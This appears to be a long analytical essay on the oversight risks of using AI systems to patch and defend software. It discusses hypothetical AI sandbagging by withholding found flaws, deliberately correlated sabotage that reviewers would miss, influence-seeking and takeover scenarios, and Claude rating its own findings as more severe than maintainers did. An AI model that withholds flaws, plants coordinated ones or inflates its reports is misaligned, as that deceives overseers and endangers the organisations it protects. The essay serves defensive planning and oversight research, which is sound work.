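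The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Attackers look for unusual inputs, so an average over ordinary inputs may understate how far security flaws are shared. The models in the study were mostly small or old, and Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all the models solved or nearly all failed. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to current systems working on easy fixes.

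Buying from different suppliers might reduce the overlap, but the evidence is mixed on how much. Nogueira and colleagues got a clear benefit from mixing models. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a maker raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two to seven percentage points. Among the small models in the estimation study, those from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest.

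### Whether models judge similar models too kindly

An AI reviewer that shares a patch author's mistaken belief will probably approve the mistake. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers corrected for the models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's answers as correct, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama 51%.

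Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own will make both errors, even if it has nothing like loyalty to other models.

Both studies cover questions with fixed answers, and Goel and colleagues say they have shown a correlation rather than a cause. Still, the results are a reason for a defender to distrust a miss rate measured on other authors' flaws. The 10% to 19% miss rates for leading models came from published vulnerabilities, mostly in software written by people. A model could miss more flaws when it reviews patches written by a close copy of itself.

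Automatic tests can have a similar bias. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests based mainly on model-written programs missed mistakes in human-written code much more often than mistakes in model-written code. In a patching programme, such tests would probably catch a model's usual mistakes more reliably than its unusual ones, and a deliberate flaw may not resemble a usual mistake.

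### Sound pieces, overconfident whole

Shared errors also cause trouble for whoever approves a programme, because that person has to combine many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about plans to have AI systems do alignment research. At the end of such a project, people must turn many results into one estimate of whether the next AI system is safe. Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, the overall estimate can be far too confident when the uncertainties have a common source.

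Flaws can be shared across studies even if no AI system is scheming. When copies of one model do the research, they share weights, training data and training methods. The people who review their work share biases, and the studies themselves share assumptions and techniques.

A flaw shared across audits can make repeated passes much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a planner gives even odds that a patching programme is safe, and then the programme passes ten audits. A safe programme would pass every audit, while an unsafe one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the audits are independent, the ten passes reduce the chance that the programme is unsafe from 50% to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all the audits depend on the same false assumption, which would let an unsafe programme pass them all, the ten passes reduce it only to about 9%. Passing a thousand audits with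 the same 10% risk of a shared false assumption would also leave it at about 9%.

Checking pairs of results for shared assumptions may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of results can depend on each other even when no two of them do. The dependencies can also change suddenly if many earlier results rest on the assumption that models lack some ability and a new model gains it. Relying on a few key results would simplify the dependencies, but someone would have to be trusted to choose those results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, likewise argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the blind spots are correlated, though this claim is argued rather than measured.

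The problem is probably less severe for patches than for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues say that most fields correct undetected errors through repeated trial, but that alignment lacks a safe way to do this. Software flaws eventually come to light, so a planner can compare the number found with the number predicted. If the prediction was too low, the planner can stop assuming independence, although the correction will come late for flaws that take years to surface.

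### Flaws that arrive in groups

Flaws can also depend on one another, like the three hundred that came from one misunderstood library. This makes sabotage harder to notice by counting flaws. If 200 honest flaws in 10,000 fixes are independent, the total varies by about 14 from one programme to the next. If they arrive in groups of ten, there are about 20 groups, give or take 4.5, so the total varies by about 45. There would then have to be about 110 extra flaws, instead of 36, for the defender to have an 80% chance of noticing them.

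Grouping also weakens the argument that a saboteur who plants many flaws would almost certainly be caught. If a check catches 90% of flaws and its misses are independent, all ten flaws in a programme get through only once in ten billion programmes. If a tenth of the misses come from a weakness that affects all ten flaws, all ten get through about 1% of the time. The average number that get through is still about one, but the chance that all ten do is a hundred million times higher.

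A common cause helps the defender in one way, because finding one flaw can lead to the others. A maintainer who discovers that a patch misuses a library can search the programme's other patches for the same misuse, and might fix three hundred flaws in an afternoon.

### Accidental and chosen correlation

The measurements of shared mistakes above all concern *accidental correlation*, which arises from shared difficulty, training or assumptions. *Chosen correlation* would arise if a system deliberately picked flaws that work together. There is strong evidence for accidental correlation in students' programs, AI-written code and answers to several kinds of question, but the evidence for chosen correlation is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside. *Unexploitable search* argues that a system could pursue an aim by choosing among equally good answers, but does not measure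 how often this happens.

Measurements of accidental correlation can't replace measurements on deliberate flaws, because they average over whatever mistakes happen to occur. In the earlier example with two reviewers, 2% of flaws are subtle and each reviewer misses half of those. Both reviewers miss 0.5% of honest mistakes, but they would both miss 25% of a set of flaws that were all subtle, even if they worked just as carefully. Measuring β on honest mistakes would not alert a defender to this higher rate.

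The search for a common cause could also fail. A group of accidental flaws usually shares something visible, such as the misuse of one function, but deliberate flaws might have nothing in common except their combined effect. To look for them, a defender would identify which components would be dangerous if they failed together, then have people review all the patches to those components as a set.

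The defender needs separate estimates for the two kinds of correlation. For honest flaws, the defender can use the average miss rate and a β measured with planted faults. For deliberate flaws, a prudent defender would use the miss rate on the hardest flaws they can plant, and assume that a second reviewer of the same kind catches nothing the first missed. In the two-reviewer example, that means planning for a joint miss rate of 50% instead of 0.5%.

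## Keeping account of what the system learns about defences

Suppose all 10,000 fixes are correct and none contains a hidden flaw. The programme could still leave some risk, because a system can't repair a defence without learning how it works. To fix a hospital's login software, the system reads the code. It may also learn which machines still run the old version, which alarms monitor them, and how long the hospital usually takes to install an update. Testing the patch doesn't remove what the system learned while writing it.

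A human contractor also learns about clients' defences, but only for a few clients at a time. One AI system might work for most of the hospitals in a country. By combining unremarkable facts about each one, it could identify which hospitals share a weakness. A trust ranking can miss this because it is based only on the access that one job needs.

### Classification by compilation

Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't. That association or relationship must meet the usual standards for classification. For example, a contract to repair one radar station might be public, but a full list of such contracts could show which stretch of coast currently has no working radar.

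Under this rule, size alone doesn't make a collection of facts sensitive, and someone has to identify what the combination adds. A planner can likewise ask what someone could work out from all the jobs in a programme that no single job would show. Patching 500 public code libraries may reveal very little beyond any flaws that are still open, but patching the internal systems of 50 banks may reveal, among other things, which banks would fail together.

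Lawyers call the reasoning behind the rule the *mosaic theory*. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen accepted that the theory is essentially valid but objected to how officials used it. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies invoked it more aggressively to refuse requests for information. Their claims were often impossible to disprove, because any document might complete some larger picture and only the agency could say what that picture was. In 2003, for instance, a federal appeals court let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks, accepting that a complete list could give terrorists a composite view of the investigation. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims much more closely.

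The argument can be abused in similar ways here. A critic could reject any defensive programme because the system might learn something, and an operator could refuse to publish any figures because they might help an attacker. Both should have to say which pieces of knowledge they mean, what those pieces reveal together, and who could use the result.

### What many rough answers reveal

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim made part of this idea precise in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). Suppose a confidential list marks each of n computers with a 1 if it lacks a certain security update and a 0 if it has the update. Outsiders can't see the list, but they may ask how many computers in any group lack the update. To protect the list, its keeper gives answers that can be wrong by up to E in either direction. Dinur and Nissim proved that enough of these rough answers reveal nearly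 the whole list.

The simplest version has a short proof. Suppose an outsider asks about every possible group of computers, then writes down any list that fits all the answers to within E. Let x be the number of computers that this list wrongly marks with a 1. One of the questions was about exactly these computers. Their true count is 0, so the keeper's answer was at most E. The guessed list gives a count of x, which must be within E of that answer, so x is at most 2E. The same argument limits the wrong 0s to 2E, so the list is wrong about at most 4E computers. With 1,000 computers and answers that are off by up to 10, the outsider gets at least 960 right.

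Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 1,000 computers, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that when the errors are well below √n, a practical calculation can recover almost the whole list from about n(log n)² randomly chosen questions. To prevent this, the keeper has to add much larger errors or answer fewer questions.

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a way to keep track of the loss. A release of information has a privacy loss of ε (epsilon) if changing any one record in the database changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most e to the power ε. Over several releases, these factors multiply and the exponents add, so k releases with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε. If ε is 0.01, one release can change the odds on any guess about a record by only about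 1%. After 1,000 releases, the total can reach 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about 22,000 and so gives practically no protection.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010) later showed that the total grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of k, if the keeper accepts a small chance that the limit fails. If that chance is about one in a million, the total for the same 1,000 releases is about 1.8, which limits the change in the odds to a factor of about six.

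Some of this carries over to knowledge of defences. Limiting what each job reveals offers little protection without a limit on the total, and there may be no single job at which the knowledge becomes dangerous. But a defender can't calculate an ε for patching a hospital's software. Differential privacy works because the keeper adds noise to the answers, while a system that repairs code has to see the exact code. Differential privacy also counts all records equally, whereas one fact about a bank's main gateway may matter more than a thousand facts about its printers. And kε is only an upper limit, as ten jobs on the same library may teach a system little more than one job would.

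Knowledge of defences also goes out of date when a password changes, a company replaces a server, or a patch closes a flaw. A defender therefore has to track a stock of useful knowledge that grows as the system learns and shrinks as old knowledge becomes useless, whereas the privacy loss from a fixed database can only rise. One such stock, knowledge of unfixed flaws in open-source software, is partly visible.

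### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic reported that the model had found a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect over 100 million people.

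The company also searches open-source software itself. These are the totals that Anthropic published for that search on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| All findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that Anthropic sent without the firms' review | 3,225 |
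| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

A candidate isn't necessarily a flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines it as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has examined it.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report, which contained 7,349 entries on the same date. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries leaves 5,276. Poireault describes these as real, unique vulnerabilities, which is a little generous because many of the reports went out without independent review. Of these, 217 are marked as fixed in the ledger, or 0.6% of all the findings. The article's figure of "less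 than 0.5%" is a slip.

It is unclear why the ledger shows 217 fixes and the dashboard 629. Garrity noticed a similar gap in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully. Even the larger figure is only 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported. The ledger's fixes are 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates, but this percentage makes the repair work look worse than it is, since most candidates have never reached a maintainer who could fix them.

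Between early September and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by 11,813, while Anthropic's count of patched findings rose from 421 to 629. That is about 57 new candidates for every new patch.

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". The firms reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then the maintainers design a fix. Anthropic says that by late May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and that some had asked it to slow down. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, which scans a project at the maintainers' request. Findings from this service don't wait for the firms' review, but the maintainers have more to sort through themselves.

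### What the critics say about the figures

Garrity thinks Glasswing has achieved much less than its publicity suggested. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious its findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

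If Garrity is right, the stock is less dangerous than its size suggests. But the count of exploited flaws includes only published ones, which defenders can fix, so it is weak evidence about flaws that are still secret.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected mainly that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The ledger partly meets this objection, because for each entry Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but when Anthropic publishes them later, anyone can recompute it and confirm that they haven't been changed. Still, about 30,600 of the candidates have no entry, and nobody can use the hashes to confirm that the ledger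 is complete.

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In November, OSS Scanner sent his project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. Nothing indicates that this was deliberate.

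Stenberg's results help estimate how many of the unreviewed candidates are real flaws. About 28,400 candidates had neither gone to the security firms nor reached a maintainer. At the 94% rate the firms found, about 26,700 of these would be real vulnerabilities, and at curl's rate of 11%, about 3,200 would be. The firms' rate is probably too high, because Anthropic gives them the most serious findings first and counts duplicates as real. Curl's is probably too low, because people have already examined curl very thoroughly and its maintainers have raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

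So Anthropic probably holds evidence of several thousand real flaws that the affected maintainers don't know about, including some that the firms have already confirmed. The same backlog would build up behind a well-intentioned system, because finding flaws became easy while checking and repairing them stayed slow, so it isn't evidence of sabotage. But it is a risk that checks on individual findings wouldn't measure. When the project began, Nick Reese of New York University told IT Brew (*Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly*, 2026) that such a database would be a "big target" for states and criminals.

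Publishing sooner would reduce the number of flaws kept secret, but it could expose users before a patch is ready. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will aim from January 2027 to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90. The new deadlines apply only to flaws that it has reported to maintainers, not to findings still waiting for review.

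### If the system reports 99% of what it finds

The Glasswing figures count only what the models reported to Anthropic. If a system sandbagged by reporting 99% of the flaws it found and deliberately withholding the rest, checks on the reports would not reveal this.

If a body of software has 10,000 flaws, a leading model might find about 9,000 of them, judging by the 10% miss rate on Anthropic's benchmark of published vulnerabilities. If it reports 99% of the flaws it finds, it reports 8,910 and withholds 90. After maintainers fix everything it reports, 1,090 flaws remain, made up of the 90 it withheld and the 1,000 it didn't find.

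By most measures this is an excellent result, since an outside attacker now has about a ninth as many flaws to find. But the system now has information about the 90 withheld flaws, which nobody knew about before the search. Its advantage over everyone else has also grown, because most of the flaws others might have used are gone.

If someone else then independently searches the same code and finds 80% of the remaining flaws, they will find about 872, compared with 800 after an honest first search. But they would also find about 872 if an honest first search had missed 10.9% of the flaws, and defenders know the honest miss rate no more precisely than the baseline fault rate.

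The second search is worth doing even if it proves nothing about the system's intentions, because it would find about 72 of the 90 withheld flaws. A cautious defender should expect fewer, since the system may have withheld flaws that are harder than average for others to find. If all 90 were like the one in six Mythos bugs that every other model missed in a security firm's trial, a second search with those models might find none.

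### How long a secret flaw stays secret

The value of withheld knowledge depends on how soon other people find the same flaws. The best older evidence comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of a private collection of more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws unknown to the software's maker. It found that these exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average after their discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software it was in reliably predicted how long it would last.

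Outsiders were slow to find the same flaws. They discovered and disclosed about 0.9% of the collection in a typical 90-day period, about 5.8% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) obtained a higher estimate. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, 12.7% were found by more than one party, with rates from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The two studies used different kinds of data, which may explain part of the gap. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who keep flaws private and people who intend to publish them look for different flaws and use different methods.

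A simple model shows why the rate matters. If a system withholds w flaws a year and other people find a share r of the stock each year, the stock stops growing when the two balance, at about

w ÷ r.

With 90 withheld flaws a year, and others finding 5.8% of the stock each year (RAND's figure), the stock would level off at around 1,560 after several decades. If others found half of the stock each year, it would level off at 180 within a few years.

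Recent reports suggest that r has risen sharply since RAND's study. According to *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), the Linux kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, and duplicate reports of the same bug, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, described separate groups using language models and reporting the same flaw during its embargo, while it was still supposed to be secret. In response, the Linux project changed its guidance to treat flaws found with AI as generally public, because anyone with the same tools could find them, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026).

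Even cheap models can rediscover many of these flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten of them the files that contained real vulnerabilities AI systems had discovered. Together, over repeated runs, the models found most of the vulnerabilities, although no single run did. Using several different models worked better than running one model the same number of times, because the vulnerabilities they missed only partly overlapped. The task was easier than a real search, since the models already had the right files.

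Anthropic's own delay has had a similar effect. By September, Garrity had counted 18 findings that maintainers patched before Anthropic told them about the problem. The ledger's duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck presents as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own.

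All this suggests that RAND's lifetime figures are now much too high for flaws that AI systems readily find. No one seems to have measured how far lifetimes have fallen, and duplicate reports can't provide that measurement, because they cover only flaws that at least two people found. The flaws that matter most here are those that only one system can find. They might last for years, although the gap between the best models has tended to close quickly. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

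Rediscovery also ends a flaw's secrecy without fixing it. The flaw stays open until someone writes a patch and users install it, and the Glasswing figures show how long that can take.

### Whether separate instances share what they learn

A good objection to all of this is that the system may never combine what it learns on separate jobs. A company runs an AI model as many separate *instances*, and each usually starts a job with no information about the others' work. Doing a job doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. What an instance learns while patching one hospital's software may therefore be lost when it finishes.

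The objection is right about an instance's working memory, but knowledge can persist in at least four other ways.

Logs are the most certain of these, because a programme can't operate without records. For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic stores the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. An instance that could read those records could learn about the flaws without any memory of its own, and anyone who stole the records could learn about them too. Whether instances can read them depends on how the operator has set up its systems, which outsiders generally can't see.

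Many AI agents write notes to files so that later sessions don't have to study the same code again. Anthropic's tools for security teams include one that maps a codebase and another that identifies its likely targets for attack. Their output would help an attacker for the same reason it helps defenders. Each team decides how long to keep such notes and which instances may read them, so practice presumably varies a great deal.

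Language models can memorize parts of their training text, so a later model trained on records of defensive jobs might retain particular details from them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including some that appeared in only one training document. The later model would probably also get better at finding the same kinds of weakness. How much of this happens depends on which records a company uses for training, which a customer would have to ask about.

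Finally, a copy can find the same flaw again. In Anthropic's ledger, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries, more than a fifth, were the same bug as another of the company's findings. Some of these may be two crashes from the same search with a single cause, so the figure doesn't measure how often separate instances find the same bug. But *HoF-Bench* found substantial rediscovery even by weaker models. Forgetting therefore offers little protection for public code, because an instance that forgets a flaw can search the code again.

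Clearing the system's memory helps much more with private defences than with public code. A new copy can't work out a hospital's network layout or alarm settings by reasoning alone. It would need fresh access, the old logs, someone's notes, or a model trained on either. A defender can list those routes and ask the operator about each before deciding whether limits on access are necessary. For public code, it is more useful to track how many confirmed flaws are still unfixed, how long each has been open, and who knows about it.

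## Measuring the leverage that comes with wide deployment

Even if all 10,000 fixes are sound and the system remembers nothing it saw, it can still have leverage once people can't quickly do without it. A water company that has always supplied clean water has this kind of leverage over a city.

An AI system that runs defensive infrastructure can gain leverage in four ways, and each has a fairly simple measure:

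| Where the leverage comes from | Measure | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many sites can fail at once | Share of sites covered | Hospitals, banks or power stations that would lose protection if the system stopped |
| One update can change every site | Time to revert | Hours from the release of a bad change until the sites work again |
| The people and tools that could replace the system disappear | Time to replace | Months until something else can do the whole job |
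| The system shapes what its operators see and decide | Share of decisions taken on its word alone | Decisions where nobody looked at evidence the system hadn't selected |

These are properties of a whole deployment, so a per-task check measures none of them.

### Many sites failing at once

An AI system could make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still cause larger accidents. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, suggests this might happen where AI underpins connected systems, because one failure could then bring down all of them instead of just one.

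If 1,000 hospitals each lose their security software on 1% of days, independently of each other, ten are without it on an average day, and the number hardly ever exceeds 20. If they all switch to one shared system that fails half as often, each hospital is better off on average. But on about two days a year all 1,000 lose protection together, and none of them can send patients to a neighbour that still has it.

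The share of sites covered depends heavily on which sites the planner counts. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for protecting large organizations' computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The share was far higher among US hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The services that failed included fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans.

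The 34% is a rough figure because all the hospitals in the study used the same brand of patient records software, and the team worked from outside by scanning the hospitals' internet connections. The team had those scans only because it was already watching for ransomware attacks. Tully and colleagues know of no organization in the United States that can track such outages across the health system in near real time.

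A hospital that buys a defensive AI system may not know how many other hospitals have bought it too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that as AI agents start to deal with each other across organizations, the means of controlling the risks move beyond any one organization's reach. Somebody has to add up the coverage for the whole country. Counting by underlying model makes more sense than counting by brand, because two products built on one model may share its blind spots.

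### One update for every site

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update reached an average of about 109,000 machines a minute.

Withdrawing the update did not fix the machines that had already crashed, because someone had to repair each of them by hand. Most of the hospital services that Tully and colleagues tracked came back within six hours, but about 8% stayed down for more than two days. According to CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*, it took most of a week to restore 97% of the machines running Falcon, and the insurance services company Parametrix put the losses of Fortune 500 companies at over $5 billion. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that about 99% were back online by the evening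 of 29 July, which was close to a full recovery because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. A planner who measured the time to revert by the withdrawal alone would record 78 minutes, even though the sites needed more than ten days to recover.

The mistake was small. Falcon expected 20 pieces of data, and the update supplied 21. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic check let the file pass. CrowdStrike had sent out four similar updates since March without trouble, and the company cites that record as one reason it trusted this one.

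A gradual release would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already released new code in stages, first on its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it classed this update as configuration data, which went to everyone at once. It has since started releasing configuration data in stages too. In an AI programme, changes such as a reworded instruction or a new model behind an old product name could bypass staging in the same way, and a planner should check which of them can.

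CrowdStrike's failure was obvious within minutes, but malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion software went undetected for about eight months. Organizations use Orion to monitor and manage their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds and added the code to genuine Orion updates. Customers could download those updates from late March to early June 2020, and a security firm first found evidence of the campaign that November.

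SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The larger number is the better guide to leverage, because the smaller one depends on what the intruders chose to do, which was mostly to spy on a few valuable targets. GAO says that with the access they had, they could have carried out far more destructive operations.

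Nearly all the time it takes to revert a quiet change like this one passes before anyone notices it. Even after the clean-up, GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access to some networks.

### The monoculture argument and its critics

The worry about everyone relying on the same software predates current AI systems. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that one attack could reach nearly all personal computers because they ran Microsoft Windows. They thought that only attacks on two kinds of target could endanger a whole society. Some targets are unique and indispensable, such as an airport's flight control, and a government can protect those by concentrating experts and money on them. The others are ordinary machines that share a flaw, which lets an attack spread from one to the next. Protecting against such an attack requires machines of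 a different kind, because spares of the same kind have the same flaw.

They also objected to lock-in, arguing that Microsoft had tied its programs together so tightly that customers could hardly replace one without replacing the rest. They wanted governments to cap any operating system's share of a critical industry.

A widely used defensive AI system would be both kinds of target, because its copies would be alike everywhere and the developer's servers that update them would be unique and indispensable.

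The critics replied that variety is expensive. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange between Geer and Dave Aucsmith, Aucsmith points out that airlines standardize their aircraft because that makes buying and maintaining them cheaper, even though a design fault could then affect more of the fleet.

Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later came to agree with part of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still called monocultures dangerous but found three weaknesses in the argument. First, computers that run the same software differ more than they seem to, because their settings, firewalls and neighbours differ. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is far safer than two that less expert staff have set up. Third, two systems are little better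 than one. The diversity of South American potatoes comes from hundreds of varieties, and a network with two kinds of machine can even be weaker than a network with one, since an attacker can enter through either kind.

The point about expertise carries over to AI, and it is probably the best argument for letting one very good system guard everything. The point about settings is weaker for AI than it was for Windows. A worm that uses one fixed method fails wherever a machine is set up differently, but a defensive AI system may have chosen the settings at each site itself, so the differences offer little protection against it.

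I would expect the claim that two is little better than one to fail for leverage, though it may well hold for attacks.

A hospital with two suppliers can switch to the second if the first fails or makes demands, even if a clever attacker could get past both.

### Losing the people and tools that could take over

When a programme goes well, it tends to become harder to replace. Suppose an AI system guards a country's hospitals for five years and does nothing wrong. At the start, there are enough human specialists to take the work back within three months. But the hospitals no longer need them, so a fifth of those who remain leave the field each year and nobody trains successors. After five years, about a third are left. If the time to replace the system is inversely proportional to the number of specialists, it has risen from three months to about nine.

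Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task can stop investing in the human skills for it before the system arrives, which makes the takeover more likely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment."

Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how long replacement takes. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), the military's Maven targeting system was reportedly running Claude when the war on Iran began on 28 February. Six months was a deadline, so it doesn't show how long a full replacement would take. But even the Defense Department,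 which has more money and authority than most customers, could not switch immediately.

The other case concerns Chinese models with downloadable weights, which American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted because they are cheap and easy to customize. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing these models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want restrictions now, and a long estimate helps their case. Still, the example separates two sources of leverage that usually occur together, the maker's control over a model and the difficulty of removing it. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to accept the maker's updates, and the maker can't switch the model off, but the company may still need years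 to remove it.

A planner can run a trial to measure how long it would take to replace the AI system. If people take over the system's work at one hospital in 20 for a month, they find out what has been lost, such as passwords nobody has recorded or a tool that no longer runs. Scaling up from that trial will probably underestimate the time, because in a real emergency every hospital would need the same few specialists.

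### What the operators see and decide

Even a system that reports only true statements has to choose which of fifty a manager reads first. If the manager has no other source, that choice can determine what the manager decides.

Counting human approvals is a poor way to measure the leverage a system gains from wide deployment. Suppose a hospital's system handles 10,000 security alerts a month. It dismisses 9,500, and analysts reopen 300 of those using the original records. It passes the other 500 to analysts, who check the original records for 100 and read only the system's summary for the rest. People were involved in 800 decisions, or 8%, but they checked the original records in only 400. The other 96% depended entirely on what the system decided or reported. A better count would give more weight to important decisions, so that dismissing an alert on the main patient database counts for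 more than dismissing one on a printer.

This share may rise without anyone choosing it. Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world full of AI systems that are fast, numerous and expert in their own domains, which makes it hard for people to follow what is going on. People who deploy an AI system now usually have to understand the domain quite well, but he expects AI to take over that work too.

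### Correlated breakdown

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of where such dependence could lead. Half of it concerns systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. The other half concerns systems that seek influence.

Training favors systems that perform well, and performing well is a way to gain influence, so training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence. At first, these systems would gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Some would fail occasionally, but if people handled these small failures well enough, there might never be a medium-sized one to warn them. Meanwhile, society would come to rely on automation so much that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave.

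Christiano thinks the breakdown would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail under the strain, which makes conditions stranger for the others and causes more of them to fail. The systems don't need to coordinate beforehand, because the same shock reaches all of them. He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

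Hospitals have passed his point of no return if a replacement would take longer than they can manage on paper. A planner can estimate both lengths of time. If hospitals can manage for two weeks, a nine-month replacement would put them past it, but a one-week replacement would not.

The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced that agency problems with AI would lead to catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he treats an AI system as an agent, meaning someone paid to act for someone else. Agents can earn extra, called agency rents, when their employers can't see everything they know and do. Hanson expects employers' losses to these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people with more capable AI would lose more but also gain more. He knows of nothing in the large literature on agency, which usually assumes perfectly rational agents, that predicts a catastrophe.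 He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom would be worse off with cleverer advisers to choose from.

*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* reports that Christiano, when asked, didn't think his scenario implied extremely high agency rents. The paper's argument and his may therefore partly concern different things. Agency rents measure what an agent takes while the arrangement lasts, whereas Christiano is worried about what happens when it ends.

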